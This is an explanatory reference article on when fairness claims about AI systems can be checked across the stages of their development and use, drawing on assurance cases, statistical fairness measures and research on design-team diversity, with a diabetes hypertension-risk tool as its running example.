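# When fairness claims about AI systems can be checked: team diversity, statistical measures and the stages of development and use

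## What is a fairness claim, and what are the stages of an AI system's life?

A fairness claim is a statement that an AI system, or the way people made or use it, is fair in some stated respect. Developers make such claims to buyers, public bodies make them to the people they serve, and auditors test them. The claims vary widely in subject, and so does the relevant evidence. Some of it is available before anyone writes code, and some only after the system has been in use for months.

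*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) describes software that predicts whether a patient with Type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of developing hypertension (high blood pressure), for instance in the six months before the next check-up. Suppose its makers say that a diverse team designed it and that it satisfies statistical parity between men and women. Statistical parity means that equal shares of each group receive the positive prediction, which here is a warning of high risk.

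The statement about the team concerns people and past events. Anyone with access to the membership lists, minutes and meeting logs can check it as soon as the project has a team, even before a model exists. The statement about parity concerns what the software produces, and checking it requires counting the outputs of a working model. *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness* (Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues, 2024) puts the earliest moment for this at the first prototype. Whether one statement is true doesn't establish whether the other is. A team of many backgrounds may build a tool that warns 30% of men and 15% of women, while five people of the same age, sex and schooling may build one that warns equal shares.

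Testing does not automatically provide the evidence needed to check a fairness claim either. The developers of the hypertension tool measured its accuracy and its Cohen's kappa (agreement between predictions and recorded outcomes, corrected for chance) because these were the defaults in their software package. Neither figure compares one group of patients with another, so checking a claim of parity would require a separate calculation.

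### What fairness claims are about

It helps to sort fairness claims by subject. The examples below are invented, and all concern the hypertension tool.

| Subject | Example of a claim | Evidence that could show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Patients and clinicians belonged to the team that planned the tool | A membership list without them |
| Process | A clinician reviewed the choice of input variables | Project records with no trace of a review |
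| Purpose and data | Older patients make up the same share of the training records as of the clinics' patients | A count by age |
| Model | The model warns equal shares of men and women | Its predictions on test records, split by sex |
| System in use | Clinicians act on a warning equally often in every ethnic group | Records of warnings and of what clinicians did next |
| Effects on people | Untreated hypertension has fallen as much in poor districts as in rich ones | Follow-up of patients' health |

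A composition claim is a claim about who was on the team. It differs from a process claim because someone can be on the team without influencing its work, or have a lot of influence from outside it. Kaas and colleagues report that the developers consulted a clinician several times about which variables to use. This supports a process claim but doesn't establish who was on the team.

*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British civil servants, divides fairness in a similar way, into fairness of data, application (the purpose), model design, metrics, implementation, and the wider "ecosystem" of laws, markets and institutions. It has no separate category for the team, but it does distinguish a system's output, such as a prediction, from the outcome, such as the treatment a patient then receives and its effect on health. The last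 three rows of the table depend on that distinction.

Problems usually start when someone treats evidence about one subject as evidence about another. Leslie and colleagues retell a case in which hospital administrators wanted a model to score patients' need for care and used past healthcare costs as a proxy for need. Patients from racial minorities had lower costs because they had faced barriers to treatment, so the model scored them as less needy than equally ill patients in the majority. A claim that the model predicted costs accurately could have been true throughout, because the fault lay in the model's purpose and data.

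A teaching case in the same workbook describes a tool for diagnosing skin conditions that performs equally well across ethnic groups. When hospitals try it in a pilot, a limited period of real use, clinicians find that it often misdiagnoses patients with dark skin. Among Black patients, it does better for those with lighter skin than for those with darker skin. The claim of equal performance was true of the ethnic groups the developers had compared, but they should have compared patients by skin tone.

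Once a system is in use, the evidence also includes human decisions. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of the semi-automated recruitment system of Barcelona's public employment agency, found parity overall but substantial disparities between decision stages, demographic groups and employment sectors. Showing how a system affects people takes further evidence. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied Cook County, Illinois, where the assessor adopted a machine-learning model to set the home values on which property tax depends. In Chicago, the change halved the over-assessment of cheaper homes relative to more expensive ones. In Liu's example, the owner of a $200,000 home would pay about $660 less a year, an amount that error rates alone would not have revealed.

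### The vocabulary of errors

A protected attribute is a characteristic that people use to compare groups and on which the law often forbids discrimination. The UK Equality Act 2010 lists age, disability, race, sex and religion, among others. The outcome label is the recorded answer against which testers score a prediction, in this case whether the patient later developed hypertension. The label can be wrong, because a patient whose blood pressure nobody measured may be recorded as healthy. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome.

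Many models produce a score, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score from which a patient counts as high risk. "Positive" then means only that the model predicts the condition, whether or not that is good news. Take an invented test on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 developed hypertension, a base rate of 20%. The results fall into four cells, which together make up a confusion matrix:

| | Developed hypertension | Did not |
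|---|---|---|
| Model gave a warning | 150 true positives | 100 false positives |
| Model gave no warning | 50 false negatives | 700 true negatives |

A lower threshold catches some of the 50 missed patients but also gives false warnings to some of the 700 healthy ones. A tester can check statistical parity without outcome labels, using only the number of warnings in each group (250 in all here). Any claim about errors needs the labels for every group it compares, because only they separate right predictions from wrong ones. Old records already contain the labels, but the clinic has to wait six months to get them for live patients.

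### Twelve stages, and two other ways to divide a system's life

A lifecycle model divides a system's life into stages. Kaas and colleagues adopt one with three phases of four stages each, which goes back to Burr and Leslie's *Ethical Assurance* (2021).

| Phase | Stage | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Project design | 1. Project planning | Settle the aims and scope |
| | 2. Problem formulation | State exactly what the system should predict or decide |
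| | 3. Data extraction or procurement | Obtain data, for the hypertension tool from primary care records in Bradford |
| | 4. Data analysis | Examine the data's quality, origin and suitability |
| Model development | 5. Preprocessing and feature engineering | Prepare the data: the developers cut 476,000 records to 42,000 and kept 20 variables |
| | 6. Model selection and training | Choose and train a model: here four, with their predictions combined |
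| | 7. Model testing and validation | Measure performance |
| | 8. Model documentation | Record how the model works and how well |
| System deployment | 9. System implementation | Build the model into the clinic's systems |
| | 10. User training | Teach clinicians to use it and settle who answers for what |
| | 11. System use and monitoring | Use it and watch how it performs |
| | 12. Model updating or deprovisioning | Change it or withdraw it |

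*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), the introduction to the Turing Institute's workbook series, uses the same three phases as a shared rule of thumb and warns that there is often no clear line between the activities of one phase and those of the next.

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) presents a more detailed lifecycle model, limited to machine learning. It divides the lifecycle into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment, and each of these into activities. Data management, for example, covers collecting data, augmenting them with further samples where real ones are scarce, preprocessing and analysis. With this level of detail, an investigator can trace a gap between groups to a particular activity, such as augmentation. Data management also produces the verification data set, separately from the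 training set, so a claim that the verification data include enough older patients can be checked before anyone has trained a model. The lifecycle model starts from existing requirements and does not cover who wrote them or whether the project was a good idea.

The workbook by Leslie and colleagues uses a coarser division into world, data, design and ecosystem. "World" is the society that exists before the project, including its discrimination, and "ecosystem" is the economic, legal and political structures around the project. This division helps locate causes that no project team created, such as distrust of clinics, which leads some people to leave fewer medical records, but it is of little use for deciding when to run a test. Kaas and colleagues read the four parts as successive stages, with the ecosystem beginning at deployment. The workbook itself puts the entire project, from planning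 through deployment, inside "design", so all twelve stages in the table would fall within that one part.

In all of these lifecycles, systems can return to earlier stages. In Ashmore and colleagues' lifecycle, developers go back to model learning or data management if a model fails verification. Clinicians' complaints during user training may force changes to the implementation, and a large update may require developers to reconsider what the system is for. A system's outputs also influence what people do, and developers train later systems on data about those actions. Kaas and colleagues give predictive policing as a case where this loop can amplify existing discrimination. Because a system can go through the same stage repeatedly, the claim that "the model passed in testing" is incomplete without the model's version and the test date.

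### How much attention timing has had

Kaas and colleagues argue that work on fairness contains "essentially nothing" about when in the lifecycle to address it, and that most people assume the right moment is just before deployment or immediately after. They trace this assumption to the reasoning that patients encounter the system only once it is in use, so developers can leave fairness until shortly before then. They object that by that point mostly technical remedies are left, and developers treat symptoms of choices made much earlier. The hospital that equated cost with need is a good example.

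Counts of published research partly support the diagnosis. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, sorted 95 studies by stage, allowing a study to count under several. On a general software lifecycle, 46 dealt with implementation and 38 with testing, but only 7 with planning, 7 with deployment and 9 with maintenance. When they sorted the same studies on a machine-learning lifecycle, only 6 dealt with problem definition, but 34 dealt with monitoring and retraining, the most of any stage. Comparing the two lists shows that 30 of those 34 were classed as testing in the first scheme, so the high count for monitoring is mostly a result of how the second scheme divides the stages. Outside academia, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, reviewed 65 reports, blog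 posts and similar documents, and found practices mainly for data handling, for training and bias mitigation, and for monitoring and evaluation.

"Essentially nothing" is still too strong. *Assessing and Enforcing Fairness in the AI Lifecycle* (Calegari, Castañé and colleagues, 2023) had already arranged fairness notions and techniques for reducing bias by lifecycle stage, and Kaas and colleagues themselves cite Australian government guidance as an exception. Deck and colleagues make the narrower complaint that most such work maps only formal, statistical notions of fairness onto the stages. This is easier to defend, and it also explains why claims about teams and purposes are so rarely tied to a point in the lifecycle.

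### When a claim is assessable

A claim is assessable at a given stage if someone can obtain evidence at that stage that could show it to be false. Material that could only confirm the claim does not count. Being assessable does not suggest that a claim is true, and a claim can stop being assessable. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that information on a deployed system's failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover later if nobody collected it from the beginning. Similarly, if nobody took minutes at a planning meeting, it may be impossible to establish later what was discussed.

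Three points in time are worth separating for any claim: when evidence first exists, when a decision depends on the claim, and when the evidence stops applying. The three-way split is this reference's own, although others have worked on parts of it.

Evidence about a team is available from project planning, evidence about parity from the first prototype, and evidence about patients' health only some time after clinicians begin to use the tool. The subject of a claim determines how early evidence about it can exist, so evaluators cannot get that evidence sooner by being more diligent.

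A hospital signs a contract or switches on an AI system when its budget and staff allow, whether or not there is evidence about the system's fairness. Having some evidence is not enough either. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) considers a four-point difference in true positive rates between two groups and argues that an organisation cannot decide from that figure alone whether to intervene. In the paper's simulations, acting on observed gaps alone led to both false alarms and missed interventions.

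Evidence stops applying when the system or the world around it changes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had commercial language models decide on investments in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, one model still sold under the same identifier showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Facchini defines the "temporal validity" of an audit result as the period over which it accurately describes the responses returned under that identifier, and treats it as a property of the result, not of the model. Liu shows that in Cook County's southern suburbs, movements in house prices were enough to change how unequally assessments fell on cheap and expensive homes, even though the assessed values stayed fixed.

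Evidence that a diverse team designed the hypertension tool exists from project planning, and a hospital may rely on it years later when buying the tool. The claim remains true of the original design, but it no longer covers the product once other people have redesigned the model. Evidence of parity arrives later and is more easily outdated, because a new threshold or a clinic with a different mix of patients is enough to make the old count irrelevant.

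## How does a structured argument tie each claim to a stage?

By the time a clinic starts using an AI system, the evidence about its fairness is spread across meeting minutes, data counts, test reports and training records that different people wrote for different reasons. An assurance case organizes this material into a structured argument, which breaks a main claim into narrower claims and ties each one to evidence. Engineers have long written assurance cases for safety, and researchers have more recently adapted the method to fairness.

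### Main claim, intermediate claims and evidence

Kaas and colleagues start from the main claim that the hypertension tool is fair. Nobody can test that claim yet, because it doesn't specify who should be treated fairly or in what respect. The people building the argument therefore add more specific intermediate claims. "The tool does not discriminate against patients" is still vague, so they narrow it to "the tool does not discriminate against marginalised sub-groups of patients". They keep dividing the claims until they can settle each of the lowest-level ones with a document or a measurement.

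Evidence supports a claim only if some assumption links the two. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this assumption the warrant. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie illustrate it with a knock at the door, which is good evidence that a friend has arrived only if you expect the friend at that hour.

The warrant for the hypertension tool needs to be written out. *Predicting Progression of Type 2 Diabetes Using Primary Care Data* (Ozturk, Lawton and colleagues, 2023), which first described the tool, reports that the developers kept the 20 variables that appeared most often in the records, to save computing time. Kaas and colleagues add that a clinician checked the chosen variables against those a clinician would use. Neither fact shows that the variables are a fair basis for prediction. Clinics would also have to record them about equally well for every group, but patients who miss appointments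 have fewer measurements.

Tim Kelly's 1998 six-step method is a common way to build a case. The author states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it, states what the strategy assumes, and divides the claim accordingly. The author repeats these five steps until they can take the sixth, which is to cite evidence. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of an insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", so the author must first say which pump, what counts as routine and how safe is adequate. The strategy is to deal with every hazard in the hazard log, which gives three narrower claims, about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

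### From reactors and oil platforms to ethics

The safety case grew out of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) dates the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s and its theory to the 1990s, when groups at the University of York and the firm Adelard built on Toulmin's work. Both groups wanted engineers to develop the case alongside the system and maintain it while the system was in use.

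Burr and Leslie extended the method beyond safety in 2021, because a power station can run safely and still pollute. In their version, the main claim concerns an ethical goal such as fairness, and the claims beneath it cover how the project is run as well as the properties of the system. At the start, the team writes down what each stage of the lifecycle will require. In one of their examples, the team must consider during data analysis whether some patients had poorer access to diagnostic tests, which would distort the records. Once the work is done, the team replaces the plan with a statement of what it did, for instance that a panel of experts assessed the data set, and attaches the panel's report. The case starts as an outline, which the team fills in during development and later supplements with evidence from testing and use.

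Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) builds on this work. It combines a method with an open-source tool for drawing up assurance cases. Kaas and colleagues apply this framework and add a map of fairness considerations for the stages of the lifecycle.

A claim in such a case may concern one stage while its evidence comes from another. Hawkins adds a marker to the argument, the "operational claim point", where designers state what must be true once the system is in use. For the insulin pump, they claim before release that users receive adequate training, although the training records will exist only later. The argument leaves an empty place for this evidence, so readers can tell that the training is planned but not yet proven.

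Hawkins also separates arguments about risk from arguments about confidence. Everything in the risk argument must directly concern how a hazard arises or how the design controls it. Staff competence and process quality belong in the confidence argument because they give reasons to trust a piece of evidence. Under this rule, a fairness claim about a team's composition also belongs in the confidence argument. For example, including patients on the planning team may give some confidence that the list of possible harms is complete.

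*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, specifies a time period in its main claim. The system must achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "throughout its lifecycle", so a single round of testing before release can't establish the claim.

### The hypertension tool, phase by phase

**Project design.** Kaas and colleagues call for an appropriately diverse team during project planning and problem formulation, with documents and meeting logs as evidence. They want the team to look for harm to patients and also to clinicians, who may lose skills if they come to rely on the tool. They also worry that the project might entrench the habit of reducing complex biology to body mass index (BMI). Evidence about this was available only after training, when Ozturk and colleagues calculated how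 much each variable contributed to the predictions and found that BMI contributed most.

The claims about data are that its quality is sufficient and that the team has found and reduced biases. Evidence would include counts by patient group and a record of what is missing. To save computing time, the developers worked with a random subset of the Bradford records, but published descriptions of that subset differ. Kaas and colleagues put it at 42,000 patient records, Ozturk and colleagues at 43,000 patients. *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023), a safety analysis of the same tool, reports over 42,000 rows and describes a row as one visit, though it also mentions a step that left unique records for each patient. Anyone who claims that older patients make up the right share of the data has to state whether they are counting patients or visits,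 because a count of visits includes people who attend often many times.

**Model development.** The claims at this stage are that the right people cleaned the data appropriately, and that the team can justify its choice of model, performance measures and documentation. Ozturk and colleagues filled each missing value with the average for that variable. Ryan Conmy and colleagues report that typically more than half the values were missing for each variable, and warn that using averages may introduce bias. If a clinic seldom measured the BMI of one group, the model would treat many people in that group as having an average BMI. Evidence that the method is fair would have to include the share of missing values in each group and the resulting errors.

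The tool uses four models (a naïve Bayes classifier, a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine) and a fifth that combines their predictions. The developers chose the four because researchers often use them for diabetes problems. Kaas and colleagues don't think using a popular model is unfair in itself, but they want the structured argument to include the reason for the choice. They also want it to include the reasons for choosing the documentation, which clinicians must be able to understand, and the method of explaining predictions, since some methods can hide unfair predictions.

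**System deployment.** Most claims at this stage concern clinicians, whom a statistical comparison of patients leaves out. If the tool doesn't fit existing work, clinicians have to make it fit, and if training is poor, they have to teach themselves. Kaas and colleagues also ask whether a prediction counts as the opinion of a junior or a senior colleague, and what happens to a clinician who wrongly overrules the tool. Without clear answers, the clinician may become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. Evidence would include training records and written rules on responsibility.

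Monitoring raises a similar problem, because managers may expect clinicians, who are close to the tool, to watch it on top of treating patients. Kaas and colleagues accept this only if the case includes a reason why the arrangement is fair, for example that clinicians are paid for monitoring or give up other duties, and evidence that they can do it reliably. Clinicians may not be able to see the tool's overall performance, and without that they can't tell when it needs updating. The last claims are therefore that a qualified person can start an update and that the organisation has set thresholds for updating or withdrawing the tool.

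### A small argument for this tool

Kaas and colleagues offer their map as a "proof of concept" and a prompt for further thought, not as a finished case with its evidence attached. The argument below is an invented example of part of such a case. Its main claim is that using version 1 of the tool in a named group of clinics is fair to patients with Type 2 diabetes and to the clinicians who treat them, in the respects that the seven claims state.

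| Claim | Stage | Evidence | Event that would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Patients and clinicians helped to decide what the tool predicts | Problem formulation | Minutes with their proposals and the team's responses | The team changes what the tool predicts |
| 2. The data include enough patients of each sex, age band and ethnic group for a comparison | Data analysis | Counts of patients, not visits | A clinic with a different mix of patients joins |
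| 3. Filling in missing values does not raise the error rate more for one group than for another | Preprocessing | Missing values by group at once; errors by group after testing | The developers change the filling method |
| 4. The share of future hypertension cases that the tool misses differs between groups by no more than a margin fixed beforehand | Testing and validation | A confusion matrix for each group, from records with six months of follow-up | A new model, threshold or outcome label |
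| 5. Clinicians can overrule the tool without penalty and know who answers for errors | User training | Written policy and training records | A disciplinary case, or a new contract with the supplier |
| 6. The people who monitor the tool have the time and the access to do so | Use and monitoring | Staff rotas, access logs and monitoring reports | A missed report, or a cut in staff |
| 7. Clinicians follow up warnings equally often in every group | Use and monitoring | Records of warnings and of what clinicians did next | A change in treatment guidelines |

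The last column is useful when something changes. Ryan Conmy and colleagues replaced the averages with bag imputation, a method that uses machine learning to predict each missing value from the other values. In this argument, that change would reopen claim 3. It would also reopen claim 4, because a model trained on different values may make different errors. Claims 1 and 5 would stand. Without links between changes and claims, a team would either repeat every check after each change or, more likely, repeat none.

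Burr and Leslie want reviewers to judge each piece of evidence, then all the evidence for each claim together, and then whether the entire case meets its goal. The main claim may not be justified even if all seven claims supporting it are. For example, a reviewer might object at the last step that the argument leaves out people who rarely visit a clinic and so never receive a prediction.

### What the tool's test results can support

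The developers trained on 80% of the data and tested on the remaining 20%. The combined model reached an accuracy of 0.9525 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.2183. Kappa is (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is the accuracy expected from random guesses with the same shares of high-risk and low-risk predictions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the model does no better than those guesses.

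On its own, the random forest had an accuracy of 0.9504 and a kappa of 0.0000. A model that gives every patient the same answer would get these figures if about 95% of the test records belonged to one class. If this is what happened, and the combined model was tested on the same records, its accuracy and kappa imply that it correctly identified only about 15% of the smaller class. This is an inference from the published figures, because Ozturk and colleagues give no confusion matrix. An accuracy of 95% may therefore mean little, even before anyone compares groups.

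The outcome label is also a problem. The developers classed patients as high risk if their seven-day average blood pressure was above 140 systolic and 90 diastolic, and they describe no follow-up six months later. Their figures therefore measure how well the tool agrees with a blood-pressure classification. Testing the claim that it predicts hypertension within six months requires records of whether patients developed hypertension in that time.

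The published results include no comparison between groups of patients. Overall accuracy is not enough to show that the system satisfies a chosen statistical measure of fairness, although Kaas and colleagues remark that measures of accuracy may suffice as evidence. Suppose a model makes 50 errors on 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 95%. If 5 of the errors fall among 800 patients of one ethnic group and 45 among 200 of another, accuracy is 99.4% for the first group and 77.5% for the second.

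Splitting accuracy by group would reveal that gap, but it still wouldn't establish statistical parity, or equal shares of warnings. In this second invented test, accuracy is equal and parity fails:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Developed hypertension | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Correct warnings | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| False warnings | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Missed cases | 0 | 25 | 25 |
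| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Share with a warning | 15% | 5% | 10% |

The model misses half of the women who go on to develop hypertension and none of the men. The remark is defensible if "measures of accuracy" means the figures that the chosen fairness measure requires, calculated for each group. Elsewhere in the paper, Kaas and colleagues come closer to this by asking for documentation that the tool did not violate the chosen measures during testing. An assurance case should name the exact figure, because a reader who sees "accuracy: 95%" under a fairness claim may well assume that someone has compared the groups.

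### Confirmation bias, and the replies to it

That mistake is easy to make in a document meant to support a conclusion. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, in which engineers who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and ignore the rest. The usual example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers.

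Specialists in safety cases largely accept that confirmation bias is a risk. Habli and colleagues count it among the credible criticisms of safety cases, though they reject the charge that engineers write them only at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research according to which a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

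Late timing makes the bias worse, since a team with a finished product is under pressure to approve it. The hypertension tool is exposed to this problem because Ozturk and colleagues left a safety case and the wider ethical questions for future work, so the models already existed when Kaas and colleagues applied their framework. Applying the framework could reveal that nobody had justified the default measures, but only after the developers had chosen them.

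Leveson (2014) favoured required procedures in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, arguing that people who must follow a set process do not choose what to show the regulator, so confirmation bias cannot affect what the regulator sees. This works only as well as the process, as the hypertension tool's default measures show. A regulator could require a comparison of groups, but would have to know in advance which groups and errors matter in each setting.

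Hawkins keeps the argument but requires developers to look for significant challenges each time they divide a claim, before they go further. A challenge can rebut the claim with evidence that it is false, or undercut it by showing that the evidence given for it doesn't support it. Against claim 4 above, a rebuttal would be a test in which the tool missed far more cases in one ethnic group. An undercutting challenge would be that the test supporting the claim included only twelve patients from that group, too few for equal results to mean much.

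The developers can then answer the challenge by showing that it is mistaken, changing the system or the argument, adding reasons for confidence, requiring something of the system's operators, or setting up monitoring. In the pump example, earlier experience with such devices reveals allergic reactions missing from the hazard log, so the developers add the hazard and a matching claim. Hawkins advises keeping a record of challenges even after the developers have answered them, so that later readers can see what the team considered.

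Self-criticism is limited because the people who write the challenges also want the project to succeed. A fixed set of prompts can help. Ryan Conmy and colleagues used one from the chemical industry. Analysts apply words such as "no", "more", "part of" and "early" to each input and ask what could go wrong. For BMI, "no" led them to consider that the training data might contain nobody from some ethnic group with a higher genetic risk of hypertension, and "early" that the recorded BMI might be out of date by the time of diagnosis. One of their remedies was for an expert to review the database by hand, though they concede that its size would make this difficult.

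The other safeguard is independent review, which Hawkins provides for, possibly several times during development. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) recommends assurance after each stage where practical constraints allow, and uses a matrix of stages and stakeholders to decide whom to ask about what. A reviewer can still ask for records from a missing group during data analysis, but may only be able to recommend a warning label after deployment.

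### Does an assurance case change decisions?

Habli and colleagues found little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve, even after decades of use. The main review of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviewees' accounts of their own experience. They judged accounts of successful large projects to be little more than detailed anecdotes. They also point out that money spent on a safety case could fund other safety work, so safety cases should be compared with those alternatives.

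Burr and Leslie likewise call the evidence inconclusive and repeat two explanations from the safety literature. Catastrophes are too rare for statistical analysis, and industries write their cases so differently that it's hard to tell which part had an effect. The first explanation is weaker for fairness, because a clinic may issue warnings every day and researchers could measure gaps between groups within months.

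Newer work has mostly extended the method. In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) build ethics assurance cases from users' requirements, evidence that the system meets them, and validation by ethics experts or regulators. They borrow a hazard analysis from safety engineering, treat loss of fairness as one of the losses to prevent, and apply the approach to a system that shortlists job applicants. A trial on one system can show that a team can complete such a case. Finding out whether the case changed any decision requires a comparable project without an assurance case, or at least a dated record of what the team intended before each challenge and what it did afterwards.

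Habli and colleagues consider duplicate projects too expensive for most organisations, so the dated record is the more realistic option. The published history of the hypertension tool includes one change that such a record might have captured, the switch from averages to bag imputation. Ryan Conmy and colleagues made the switch to prevent bias, but they attribute it to their reading of research on missing data, not to an assurance case.

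## What does a diverse design team show about a system's fairness?

Someone who says that a diverse team designed the hypertension tool may be claiming only that the team was diverse (a composition claim). Or they may be making a stronger claim, either that the members who made the team diverse affected its decisions (an influence claim) or that their presence made the tool fairer (an effect claim).

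From the start of a project, a membership list can settle a claim about who is on the team. Evidence that members influenced the design appears only once work is under way. It could include minutes in which a patient objects to an input variable, the team's reply, and the list of variables before and after. A claim about how the team's composition affected the tool requires comparing it with the tool a different team would have built from the same brief, and a single project doesn't produce that second tool.

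Kaas and colleagues want meeting logs as evidence that a team is "appropriately diverse". A log that merely lists who attended supports only a claim about the team's composition. To support a claim about members' influence, a log has to record what people proposed and what the team then changed. Even then, it rarely shows whether somebody else would have raised the same point later. Neither kind of log supports a claim about the effect of the team's diversity on the system's fairness.

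### Who decides that a team is diverse enough?

The word "appropriately" does not specify a standard. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, take three concepts of diversity from the philosophy of science. Under the egalitarian concept, a team is most diverse when it has equal numbers of members from every group. Under the representative concept, it is most diverse when each group's share of the team matches its share of a reference population. The normic concept is based on history and power, so a team becomes more diverse as its membership shifts away from the dominant group, or towards groups that have been excluded from decisions.

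These concepts can rank the same teams differently. In this example, adapted from theirs, group A has long held most positions of power and group D has long been excluded from them.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Team 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Team 2 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Blau's index, a common egalitarian measure, is 1 minus the sum of the squared group shares. Both teams score 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.56. A team split equally among four groups would score 0.75. Team 2 is more diverse on a normic concept, but Team 1 is more diverse on a representative concept, because it would need to replace only 20% of its members to match the population, compared with 40% for Team 2.

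Whoever writes the claim therefore chooses a concept of diversity, the attributes to count and often a reference population. For the hypertension tool, that population could be the residents of Bradford, patients with Type 2 diabetes, or the clinicians who will read the warnings. *Empower Diversity in AI Development*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, recommends that teams mirror the people a system affects. This is a representative standard, and a small team can't meet it for many attributes at once. Two sexes, three age bands and four ethnic groups make 24 combinations, so a team of six would have no member in at least 18 of them.

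A team that judges its own diversity also has an interest in the result. If it chooses which attribute to measure after recruiting, it can pick the one on which it looks most diverse. A buyer can check the claim properly only if the team wrote down its standard before recruiting, ideally after asking patients and clinicians what they would consider adequate.

A headcount also can't show whether team members have the kind of insight described by standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy. The theory holds that people in marginalised positions can sometimes see how institutions work more accurately than those who benefit from them. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga stress that belonging to a marginalised group makes such a standpoint more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A person reaches it by engaging with the issues, and whether it helps in a given setting is an empirical question.

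### Changes of staff and private attributes

A claim about a team's diversity should be tied to a particular stage, because different people work on a system at different stages. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga note that state governments tend to hire outside firms to develop models that predict reoffending, but decide themselves what the models are for. In that case, a diverse panel in the government department is not evidence that the firm's engineers are diverse. Kaas and colleagues also ask for an "appropriate team" again when developers clean the data.

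Suppose two patients help to plan the hypertension tool and leave before the developers choose the threshold for a warning. The developers could truthfully say that patients helped to plan the tool, but if they said that patients helped to design it, many buyers would think that patients had a say in who gets a warning. A list of the team's members at each stage, with the dates they joined and left, would prevent this misunderstanding.

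For some attributes, such as sexual orientation or neurodivergence, the only evidence is what people declare about themselves. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) studied students working in pairs. They collected this information on private, optional forms without names, and only after the students had finished the task. They regard LGBTQ professionals as a hidden population whose members can't be expected to disclose their identity on request. Because the forms were anonymous, no one, including the researchers, could later clarify an answer.

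People in a small group can sometimes be identified even when names are left out. If a heterosexual student learns that their pair counts as LGBTQ-diverse, they also learn their partner's orientation. Similarly, if a supplier announces that one of its five engineers has a disability, the other four may work out who it is. The supplier could instead let an independent reviewer hold the forms and publish only how many people answered, or limit its claim to roles for which it recruited openly, such as patient adviser. Both options give the buyer less detail, but staff would not have to reveal private facts to support a sales document.

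### An experiment with 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) came close to testing an effect claim. They had about 400 machine-learning engineers build algorithms to predict people's scores on a maths test from biographical details of the kind found in a job application. Each algorithm made predictions for 20,000 people, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were more experienced freelancers.

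The researchers knew the real test scores, so they could measure the error in every prediction. They also gave the algorithms pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender, to see whether the predictions changed. They assigned each engineer at random to one of four conditions:

- training data with a realistic selection bias
- training data without that bias
- the biased data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased
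- the biased data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting for biased samples

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the public registration of the trial, describes the biased version as a "dataset of convenience" whose selection was biased against women. All the engineers then had to make predictions for a representative group, much as a company might train a model on the records it happens to have and then use the model on everyone.

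Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they received it. The reminder made algorithms more accurate, mainly by making their errors less variable rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most did not follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

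The researchers found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased code, nor that engineers with low scores on an implicit association test did. The test is meant to detect unconscious associations, in this case between gender and careers.

The finding about engineers is weaker than the finding about data. The researchers could assign data at random but not sex or race, so the women in the experiment may have differed from the men in experience or other ways. The comparison also depends on the number of engineers, which is far smaller than the 8.2 million predictions. Women made up 29% of the sample, or roughly 116 people, which is about 29 per condition if the conditions were equal in size. Black and Latino engineers made up about 5%, or roughly five per condition. With groups this small, the comparison could easily miss a modest difference.

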